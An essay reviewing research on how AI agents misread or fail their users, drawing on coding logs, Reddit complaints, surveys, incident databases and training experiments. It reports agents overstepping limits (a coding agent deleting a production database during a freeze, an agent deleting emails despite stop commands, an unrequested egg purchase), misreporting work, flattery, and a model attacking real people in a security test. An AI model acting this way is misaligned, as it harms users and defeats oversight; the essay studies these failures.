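| Challenging the model's reasoning | Productive in 81.5% of cases |
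| Asking for simpler output | Productive in 80.3% |
| Correcting a factual error | Productive in 76.8% |
| Clarifying questions and other checks for a misunderstanding | Productive in 67.1% |
| Direct repairs overall | Productive in 61.8% |
| Rewording the request | Unproductive in 19.8% |
| Trying again without an image | Unproductive in 40.4% |

The more successful responses gave the model new information about what was wrong, while rewording often repeated what it already had. That would explain the difference in success, but so would the circumstances in which people choose each response. Someone who can correct a factual error already knows the right answer, and someone who removes an image may be facing a technical limit that no wording can overcome. The figures therefore don't show that users would do better by challenging the model instead of rewording.

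### Failures that nobody mentions

All these measures depend heavily on users showing that something is wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked for failures users never mentioned. The study used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their chats be published. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no open sign of a problem.

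In one common type, which Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, the model pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that neither side points out the difference. If the developer had accepted the infinite scroll without comment, the case would have been a silent mismatch, and Tang and colleagues would not have counted it.

The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the models in them are obsolete. Potts and Sudhof therefore gave 2,000 of the opening requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Between the original models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers that skipped a needed clarification fell from 39.5% to 21.7% and silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, but answers that delivered more than the user wanted rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

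Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because each exchange ended with the model's answer and the user had no chance to object. The same problem affects the original 79%, because 63% of the conversations had only one user message. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure is probably a better guide to people who continue working, but it still implies that a method relying on complaints would miss many failures.

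A silent mismatch is also difficult to verify. If a user never says what they wanted, the model that labels the conversation has to infer it from the same request the first model may have misread. Potts and Sudhof had two models label a sample, and the models' decisions agreed 94% of the time. But both models worked from the same summaries of signals in the conversations, and their agreement doesn't show that either inferred the user's goal correctly.

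### What logs leave out

A developer who dislikes the infinite scroll an agent built may replace it by hand. The chat then contains no correction, so the episode is missing from any count of complaints. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* lists 24 behaviours as signs of good collaboration with AI, but 13 of them happen outside the chat, where its researchers could not easily track them.

Users may also miss failures because agents now produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write. Logs of these employees' work could contain fewer complaints only because the employees had checked less of what the agents wrote.

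*SWE-chat* collects a session only if the developer saves something from it to the project's history, so it can also miss sessions that were abandoned because the agent's work was useless. The average success rating for the collected sessions is 73.2 out of 100. Nobody knows how many abandoned sessions are missing, but if they made up 20% of the total and each deserved a zero, the average would be 58.6.

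Acceptance is also weak evidence that an agent did what someone originally wanted. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical task with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. In a log, each of those choices would look like an expert making a decision and an agent carrying it out. Some analysts may have had no firm preference beforehand, so the result doesn't show that the agent overrode their intentions, but readers of a log couldn't tell whether it had.

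Errors by the models that label conversations are harder to catch when nobody can read the originals. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. The models' labels initially matched human labels 56% of the time, and the researchers revised the questions until all the labels matched on those same conversations. That result is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations. In a report on the programme that supplied the data, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some questions from its outside partners worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

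Whether outsiders can check for such errors depends on who holds the data:

| Study | Who holds the conversations | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Developers, in public repositories | The original sessions, where they remain public, and the researchers' labels |
| *SWE-chat* | Developers, with a cleaned copy from Stanford | The sessions, without personal details |
| Shao and colleagues | Anthropic | Totals for groups of conversations |
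| Anthropic, on Claude Code | Anthropic | Published results |
| Potts and Sudhof | The public WildChat collection | The conversations and the researchers' labels |

Anthropic could review its partners' work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but their agreement gave it no other say over the findings. Anthropic removed or altered less than 5% of the data in each study. The Stanford researchers could not inspect the conversations with Claude themselves, so they still had to rely on Claude's reading of them.

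The public datasets are easier to check but less typical. The coding logs come from developers who work in public and chose to record their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* come from the company that makes the recording tool. The logs include no private company projects. Agents on those projects may have more trouble if the code is old and undocumented, or less if the internal libraries are well organised.

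## What users and incident records report

Some failures that leave no trace in a chat come up later, in an online complaint or an interview. Researchers have therefore read what people post about their agents, surveyed users, watched them at work and reviewed public collections of incidents. Each of these sources still depends on somebody noticing the failure and thinking it worth mentioning.

### Complaints on Reddit

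The largest collection of complaints comes from Reddit, a site of public discussion forums. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts from eight forums about agents and language models, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent doesn't carry out a job the way the user expected. They excluded general complaints, service outages and problems the agent couldn't solve.

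The researchers first sorted 120 posts by hand. They then had a language model, GPT-5.1, search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, which brought the total to 23 categories. Finally, GPT-5.1 labelled the whole collection. It found failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7%, with 6,623 separate instances between them. The eight largest categories were:

| Category | What the agent does | Share of instances |
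|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running after it has stopped making progress | 15.4% |
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the expected course, such as a plan the user approved | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Misreports what it did | 10.3% |
| Resource inefficiency | Uses far more time or money than the task warrants | 9.1% |
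| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Takes on work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Premature termination | Stops before the task is done | 4.5% |
| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |

The most common complaint has little to do with understanding the user. In one account, an agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried 294 times to stop itself. In the next two categories, which together make up about a quarter of the instances, the user had given an instruction or approved a plan, and the agent did something else. These cases look more like the broken constraints in the coding logs. Of the four failures, they most closely match not acting on what was understood, though the posts contain only the user's side.

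None of the 23 categories covers misread requests. If a developer types "add pagination" and the agent builds infinite scroll, it hasn't ignored an instruction, left the task or broken an approved plan. The nearest category is probably "planning failure", in which the agent plans something the user didn't expect. It accounts for only 1.8% of instances, whereas misread requests made up more than a quarter of the failures in the coding logs. I doubt that agents misread Reddit users' requests so rarely. The researchers were looking for failures in how agents carry out a job, and a user who gets the wrong kind of list may blame their own wording or think the agent did poor work.

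Users complained 276 times that an agent had taken a serious step without asking, and 81 times that it had asked when it should have continued working. These users might well accept more questions, at least before an agent does something they can't undo. But a deleted folder is more worth telling people about than a needless question that wastes a minute, so users would post more about deleted folders even if needless questions were far more common.

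The mix of forums also matters. The forum about Claude supplied 28% of all posts and 46% of those describing a failure. A forum for people who run models on their own computers supplied 30% of all posts and 13% of those describing a failure. This does not show that Claude fails more often, since the two groups use different tools and discuss different things.

Over the 18 months, complaints about adherence, which include ignored instructions and abandoned plans, fell from 31.43% of instances to 20.65%. Complaints about wasted resources and about agents that ran too long or stopped too soon grew as a share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so people gave them larger jobs with more room for waste. That is plausible, but the share of adherence complaints could also fall without their becoming less frequent, if other complaints increased. The coding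 logs show the opposite trend, with broken constraints making up a growing share of failures over much of the same period, though the categories aren't identical. Users may have become so used to broken instructions that they object in the session but no longer post about it.

Human annotators agreed with 95% of the failures GPT-5.1 identified, but GPT-5.1 found only 66% of the failures they identified. The 66% is probably too high, because 70 of the 95 posts in this check were ones GPT-5.1 had already flagged. Only the other 25, picked at random, could show how often it missed a post entirely. The true number of posts describing a failure is therefore probably well above 4,367.

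### What people remember and what has happened to them

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who use agents heavily, nearly half of them software engineers. The first question was open-ended and asked respondents to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories.

Each participant then read short scenarios, one for each of five categories, and said whether anything like it had happened to them. Between 14 and 17 people judged each category. The scenarios brought back a great deal. Of the 16 people who read about an agent that flatters or apologises too much, 13 had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it in answer to the open question. The experiences also differed from what people post about:

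| Failure | Share of Reddit instances | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Keeps running without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Gets round a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passes a check but misses the point | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
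| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Across all 23 categories, there was essentially no correlation between how often people recalled a failure unprompted and how many had experienced it (−0.06). There was also essentially none between the Reddit ranking and experience (0.03).

With only 23 categories, though, a measured correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to 0.4. Figures based on 14 to 17 people are also noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. A weak link could therefore exist, but a strong one is unlikely. The survey also counted people who had met a failure at least once, while the Reddit analysis counted instances, so a failure that happens once to nearly everybody will rank high in the survey and low in the Reddit analysis.

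This is a problem for every survey that asks people what goes wrong with their agents. People answer an open question with what comes to mind, and they post what they think is worth posting. Both sources are good for discovering kinds of failure, but neither can show which kind is most common, so the category at the top of the Reddit list, with 15.4%, may not be the most common failure.

Scenarios help participants remember failures, but they cover only those somebody thought to write about, and participants can report only what they noticed. More participants had experienced the failures that they rated easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46), as one would expect if the hidden ones had also happened to them without their knowing. All three methods could miss a silent mismatch, where a plausible answer serves the wrong goal. To measure a failure rate, researchers would have to review each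 result from a fixed set of recent tasks with the person who asked for it.

Participants rated the more serious failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. They rated getting round security controls, acting without asking and misreporting work as both serious and hard to spot. Participants were judging written scenarios, so their ratings don't measure how often people miss serious failures in practice. The correlation may also arise partly because a failure can seem worse when it might go unnoticed.

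People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. They may have learned that it was manageable. But people who had the failure without noticing it would have reported that it hadn't happened to them, so the experienced group includes only those who noticed. A failure rated as minor can also cause a lot of work. One participant rated a failure "slightly serious" after discarding all the agent's changes and redoing the fix by hand.

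### What newcomers leave out

When participants in that survey described what they would do differently in the long run, the most common answer, at 36%, was to change the instructions. That works only if users can tell what the instructions lacked. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reports a study in which 31 people who had never used an agent tried to work this out. Each person did two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development. They used either Manus or OpenAI's Operator, both general-purpose agents, and said what they were thinking as they worked.

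Most participants finished their tasks and were impressed. Making slides with Manus scored 90.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, the best result in the study. But the instructions asked for slides that participants would be willing to present, and almost none of the Manus users were ready to present theirs without editing them. People can evidently rate an agent highly even when its work isn't yet what they wanted.

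The agents often made wrong assumptions about their users. A participant who asked for slides about bats got pictures with hardly any text, which might suit an expert who could talk through them. "It thinks I'm an expert at bats," the participant said, "but I don't know much." An experienced traveller got advice about currency and about smiling in public. Another participant complained that the agent never asked whether they wanted one bed or two. In each case the agent failed to ask for information it needed and that the person could have given in a few words.

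One participant described the gap this way: "So it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". More effort from either side alone can't fix this, because the user doesn't know which facts the agent needs and the agent may not know that a fact is missing.

Some participants planned to work step by step and typed only the first step, which the agents then treated as the whole job. Others wrote long opening messages because they thought they had to get everything right at once. Both habits make sense when the user and the agent don't know each other and can't easily interrupt each other.

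More questions wouldn't have pleased everyone. One participant was annoyed when Operator asked them to take over and sign in to a slide program before it had produced anything, and compared it to giving someone a job and having it thrown back. The same person had been waiting for the agent to ask for more information, and felt that the slides covered 70 to 80% of what they had expected. They objected to being asked for help with the software instead of being asked about the talk.

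The products are from 2025, and Operator no longer exists as a separate service. The study has no count of how often the agents made wrong assumptions, and first-time users are easily impressed. It is better evidence of how people and agents misunderstand each other than of how well current agents perform.

### How experienced users compensate

People who have used agents for longer write much more. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 researchers, engineers and designers to brief a new team member on a project lasting several months. Each had 20 minutes to write a version for a human colleague and 20 minutes to write one for an AI. Half wrote the human version first.

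The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. The colleague got a goal, the reasons for it and some open questions, while the AI got templates, lists of things to produce, sources to use and rules about when to stop and report. One designer told the AI to check in every day and answer set questions, then had to add that it was otherwise free to explore.

The participants gave common ground as a reason for the difference. One, who was planning a home renovation, listed the city departments and forums that the AI should consult. He said a person wouldn't need the list because he would have hired someone who knew where to go. The imaginary colleague was new to the team and had no more history with the project than the AI did. Participants relied on the first of Clark and Marshall's kinds of evidence, a shared community, and took the hiring process as proof of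 it. They had no equivalent proof for the AI, even if it knew a lot about building permits.

This counts against the idea that misreadings happen because people explain less to agents than they would to a colleague. Participants in this study gave the AI about twice as much explanation. But they were experienced users at one technology company, and the newcomers with the bat slides had not given this extra explanation.

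Nobody ran an agent on these briefs, so the study shows only what users believe agents need. Those beliefs may be out of date, because participants were told to imagine models from the generation of Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, and Petridis and colleagues expect some of the step-by-step detail to become unnecessary. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick something powerful and hard to maintain. The engineer thought a colleague would see that the project needed something simple, but a current model might see that too.

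Longer briefs also give the agent more explicit constraints to break, including every rule about when to stop and report. Several participants said that they often don't know what they want at the start of a project. More detail can't help with that, and they wished for an AI that would question a plan before carrying it out.

### Regret after a success

A user can also get the result they asked for and still wish the agent had gone about it differently. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages from the user's computer. The students used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days and check whether an assignment was ready to hand in. After each task, they rated the agent on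 scales from 1 to 5.

For the email to a professor, trust dropped to 3.10 and the wish for the agent to ask before acting rose to 4.65. Checking the assignment produced no such reaction, although a mistake there could mean submitting the wrong file for a grade. Students could verify the agent's answer about the assignment before acting on it, but they could not take back an email once the professor had received it. Students consistently expressed regret when the agent acted without a preview, even when they rated the output a success.

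The written scenario was to draft *and send* the email, so an agent that sent it had probably done what the student typed. But the students seem to have wanted to read the draft before it went out, which is so obvious to most people that they wouldn't think to mention it. Nothing in the finished email showed that this step had been skipped, so anyone scoring it, including the student, could fairly call it a success.

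Of the four failures, this was a failure to ask, although the student could have checked a short preview in a few seconds. But only one task in the study had the agent do something irreversible that an outsider would see, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of the audience or the awkwardness of writing to a professor. The documents were also made up and the email account was a test account, so the students had nothing real to lose.

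### What gets into the incident record

Public incident collections include cases where people did have something to lose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, draws on two such collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. Both summarise publicly reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or controversy, and together they held 3,754 records in June 2026.

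The team searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic" and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against the linked news reports and kept 695. They dropped the other 255 because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the problem didn't arise between the agent and the people dealing with it.

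The team checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 cases, or a quarter of all that qualify. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of categories is more reliable than the number of cases in each.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can belong to several. The largest kind, with 261 cases, is "boundary violation", in which the agent reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated. The category covers more than overreach. In one case, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it gave her lighter skin and blue eyes. In another, a chatbot denied having access to a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's, though it had not misread the request. The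 team also defines agents broadly. In 453 of the 695 cases, a person was involved at every step, as in an ordinary chat.

Boundary violations make up 38% of the cases where a person was involved at every step (170 of 453) and 38% of those where the agent took the lead (91 of 242). These shares don't show whether giving agents more freedom makes them more likely to overstep, because the collections hold only failures and nobody knows how many times people used each kind of system without incident.

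They don't hold a representative sample of failures either. A case enters the record if somebody notices it, a reporter or researcher writes about it and an editor adds it to the collection. Severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news are probably over-represented, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and problems that a company catches internally rarely appear. The infinite scroll would never have been included. The cases also run from 2016 to 2026, and most of those with highly autonomous agents are recent, so comparing them with the other cases partly compares new technology with old. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from the size of the counts.

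The records are more useful individually, as evidence that a particular failure can happen and roughly how. But neither collection records how many steps the agent had taken since a person last said anything, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result.

### Eggs, a database and an inbox

A journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen through Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and charged about $31 to his card.

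The agent most likely guessed wrong about what "find" meant. The word normally asks for an answer, not a purchase, so the agent had the information it needed, but people do say "find me some eggs" when they want the eggs. Even as a purchase it was a poor choice, because $31 is not cheap for a dozen eggs. The agent also failed to ask before buying. If a mistaken purchase wastes $31 and answering a question takes 30 cents' worth of the journalist's time, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99% sure. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent with permission only to report would have returned a list. That agent could have misread the request just as badly without the journalist ever knowing.

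In the second case, in July 2025, a company founder had put Replit's coding agent under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent ran destructive commands on the live system and deleted the business's production database. Afterwards it reported, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze".

The best explanation is that the agent understood the freeze but failed to act on it, given how often the founder had repeated the instruction. The agent's ability to state the rule it had broken is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A model that writes an explanation afterwards has the record of the deletion, and often the user's angry reaction as well, so it can describe the breach correctly whether or not the freeze played any part in its choice of command. The freeze may have dropped out of the context window before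 the deletion, in which case the agent was missing information. Or the agent may have taken the freeze to cover code but not the database, in which case it guessed wrongly. Only a record of the agent's reasoning before the deletion could confirm which of these happened.

Whatever the answer, a model may not follow a rule typed into a chat, but a database configured to block the command would have survived all three kinds of failure.

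In the third case, a director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent begin deleting her Gmail inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she got to her computer and shut down the program. By then, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

"Stop" leaves nothing to interpret, so this part of the incident wasn't a misreading. The model may have lacked information, because the program around it may not pass on new messages until a batch of work is finished. That problem would need a repair to the program. If the messages did reach the model in time, it failed to act on an instruction it could hardly have misunderstood, and the model itself would need the repair. How the deletions began is a separate question that depends on what she had asked for. If she had told the agent to wait for her approval, it made the same kind of error as in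 the Replit case. If she had asked it to clean up the inbox, it may have started with a wrong guess. Wang and colleagues describe her attempts to stop the agent but not her original request.

News reports can't settle such questions, but researchers can sometimes rerun an incident and question the model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people who had no part in it. AISI (2026) calls this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

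That is better evidence than a confession would be that a model can understand a situation and still not act on that understanding, because the researchers could question the model themselves in the same kind of situation. It doesn't quite show that a model will carry on when it knows it is doing harm, because Mythos 5 often reasoned during the task, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It could give the right answer when asked, much as the models in the supermarket story could say what Mary knew about the crisps, and then work from a different answer when doing a task.

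## What changes when agents ask, remember or are trained differently

Attempts to reduce misreadings also test explanations of what causes them. If an agent builds infinite scroll only because nobody told it that the team uses numbered pages, a note saying so should fix the problem. If the agent reads the note and still builds infinite scroll, the mistake has another cause. A remedy can also work for reasons its designers didn't expect, so it matters what each experiment changed and measured.

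### Judging a reply by what follows it

Training on human preferences makes models less likely to check that they have understood. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this happens because raters usually compare candidates for the next reply only. A clarifying question looks incomplete beside a full answer, and the raters never see what the model would have done with the user's response.

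Their method delays the rating until the exchange has gone further:

1. The model proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
2. Several people who meant different things by the request respond to each question.
3. The model gives each person a final answer.
4. Each question scores the share of people who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share whose meaning it happened to fit.
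5. Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely. A tie goes to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

Suppose five developers type "add pagination", and three want numbered pages while two want infinite scroll. Building numbered pages at once scores 0.6. Asking which kind they want scores 1 if the model can then build either. If it can build only numbered pages, asking also scores 0.6, and the tie goes to building. A question is therefore rewarded only when the model can use the answer.

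The experiments used simulated users and short factual questions that human annotators had interpreted in different ways. In one comparison, Llama 3 was trained on the same candidate questions, scored either by an ordinary reward model built from ratings of single replies or by the final answers they led to. The model's answers scored 31.5 out of 100 before this stage of training, 30.9 after training with the reward model and 36.5 after training on the final answers. Two other small models also did better with the second method, by about 4.5 points.

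This supports the idea that short-sighted ratings are part of the cause. The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because the second method could check answers against the ones people expected and the ordinary reward model could not. The method also taught the models more about what to ask than when to ask. When a version based on Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices. The method addresses the failure to ask, and no real users took part in the tests.

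### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the same idea to longer conversations. For each candidate reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply earns the average score of those continuations:

reward(reply) = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

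Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets how heavily length counts, and engagement is a rating from 0 to 1 given by another language model.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model asked about such choices first. A rating of immediate helpfulness was higher for the unrequested extras, while the look-ahead reward was higher for the questions. On document editing, the look-ahead reward also worked better than an immediate reward made from the same three components. This is cleaner evidence than the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, because the two rewards differed only in how far ahead they extended.

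Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by 18.5% over the same model prompted to ask questions. This figure is an average of relative gains from a low base. The share of problems solved rose from 11% to 13% in coding and from 12.5% to 16.5% in maths.

The user study is more informative. In it, 201 paid participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Participants rated 56.9% of the documents written with CollabLLM as very good, compared with 39.3% for the original model. They took longest with the third assistant, which only had a prompt telling it to ask questions, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". But everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether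 people would put up with the questions if they were free to leave.

CollabLLM also asked more needless questions. On a separate test, it asked about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Whether the extra questions save time depends on how long they take to answer. Suppose a wrong build wastes 30 minutes, a question always resolves the ambiguity, and an agent that guesses on an ambiguous request is wrong half the time. If a question takes 2 minutes to answer, the extra questions save time overall when more than about 7% of requests are ambiguous. If it takes 10 minutes, about half of requests would have to be ambiguous.

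### Rewarding easy questions and personal preferences

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, include the user's effort in the reward used to train agents. Their agents can ask a simulated user questions while they work. The reward is the sum of three scores, for whether the agent completed the task, how much effort its questions took to answer, and whether it respected the user's preferences, such as asking questions only at the start. An agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one the user has to investigate.

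They then left out parts of the reward. The table gives results for vague requests to find the functions responsible for a software problem, with all scores out of 100.

| Training | Task | Low user effort | Preferences respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
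| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

When trained with the task reward alone, the agent got much better at the task but worse at respecting preferences. This is the most direct experimental support for the premise that training agents to finish tasks neglects the user. It is also encouraging that adding the other two rewards barely reduced task performance. Without a reward for sparing the user effort, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer.

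Giving untrained models a tool for asking questions did not improve their results on vague requests, because they asked poor questions. After training, the agent asked about every vague request, up from half, and rarely asked about precise ones.

Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience rate agents over 300 sessions. The trained agent's overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model without the training and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of its sessions, participants thought the number of questions was about right. It solved 71% of the problems and the untrained model solved 70%, so the training improved the experience more than the result. Participants could read the full problem description and the correct fix, and were in effect speaking for somebody else. The study shows how the questions felt to answer, but not whether they would uncover a wish that only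 the user knew. Some participants complained about generic questions, and about an agent that repeated itself without making progress when they didn't have the details it wanted.

Later work also aims to spare users effort. For example, one goal of *Asking What Matters*, a 2026 paper on rewarding better clarifying questions in software tasks, is to reduce the burden on users.

### A separate model of the user

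An agent trained to ask good questions still starts each session with no information about the user. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding agent with a second agent that only models the user. The second agent keeps complete records of past sessions, a summary of each one, and an overall profile of the user's preferences and working style. The coding agent can consult the second agent during a session, and the second agent updates the profile afterwards.

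For the main test, the researchers used 453 real coding sessions to create 15 simulated developers, each with a history of 20 sessions. They then gave the agents vague versions of 500 software problems. With Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 18.1% of the problems alone and 59.7% with its partner.

A third version could search the records of past sessions but had no partner. It did worse than the paired agents with every model, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved fewer problems (14.4%) than an agent with no history (18.7%). The records contained everything that went into the profile, so missing information can't explain its poor results. The agent needed help turning old conversations into usable conclusions, such as "this developer wants small edits".

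The jump to 59.7% probably overstates how much better the agent understood what the developers wanted. A problem counts as solved when the code passes the tests, and knowing that a developer likes short summaries doesn't help with that. But some of the simulated developers answered only one question or refused to answer an agent that asked too many, so the agent may have benefited mainly by using the profile to work out how to get the missing details from each of them. On *Ambig-SWE*, where the simulated user has no such habits, the gain was smaller, from 51.9% to 63.4%.

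Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1% with changes. Suggestions did much worse when the request was extremely vague. The study had no comparison group. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't collect the code or the conversations, so they couldn't check whether an accepted suggestion had changed the result. A user model like this addresses missing information and wrong guesses, and the evidence that it does so for real people is promising but thin.

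### Instruction files

Many software projects use a simpler form of memory, a plain-text file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent reads at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found rules about the code in 88.7% of the projects. In about half, the file includes an instruction to verify work before declaring it done, which suggests that developers are familiar with agents claiming success too early.

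In the earlier pagination experiment, an agent followed a team's decisions once it had a record of them. Larger studies that measured whether agents solved the task found little or no benefit from such records. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written instruction files for agents. With these files, the success rate was 2.4% higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and costs were up to 19% higher. Files that the agents generated themselves slightly lowered the success rate and increased costs by more than 20%.

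The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But the files could hardly have made up for vague requests, because the agents weren't given any. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them all as detailed specifications. That was sensible for measuring coding ability, but it removed the gap that a file about the team's wishes might have filled.

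*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on success, in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. With 17 tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. In the near misses, agents mostly lacked the skill to make the change correctly, and no fact in the file would have helped. One file did change how Claude worked. It included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and with it Claude ran the suite about 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7.

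Instruction files also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what Claude Code and Codex do when the file contradicts the project's code. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which summarises the results, the agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The agents had both the file and the code, but guessed wrongly about which one reflected the team's current wishes.

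An instruction file helps only if the agent follows it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared real instruction files with the changes that agents then made to the projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. If they had been forgetting at random, they would have followed more of the instructions only some of the time. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that the file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent has obeyed it, so a developer may not notice a missed rule.

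The most useful experiment here tested enforcement. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that a system called ContextCov turned the rules in instruction files into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the agent had the same rules only in its prompt. Since the agent had the rules either way, missing information can't explain the difference. Of all these remedies, automatic checks most directly address the failure to act on what was understood, which seems to be behind many of the broken constraints in the coding logs. But they only work for rules that a program can check, such as a ban on a command during a freeze, and a program can't easily tell whether a database is "something simple".

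### Plans, early drafts and more rounds of work

Another approach is to give the user more chances to step in. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose measuring "collaborative effort scaling", or how much the work improves as the user puts more effort into it. They tested this with a simulated traveller who planned trips with an agent over up to 30 rounds.

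With every model, the plans improved at first and levelled off after about five rounds. GPT-4o's final plans scored 0.48 on average, slightly below the 0.52 it scored without the user's help. Claude Sonnet 4 improved with the user's help, but only from 0.62 to 0.67. Later rounds added only 0.02 to 0.05 to the first draft's score, even though the researchers counted the best version from any round, which a real user might not have recognised as the best.

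In a second version, the agent considered whether to involve the user before taking its next step. This raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first drafts from 0.40 to 0.65. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4, it made almost no difference to the best plan and slowed early progress, so an impatient user would have ended up with a worse plan. Some remedies of this kind may stop being useful as models improve.

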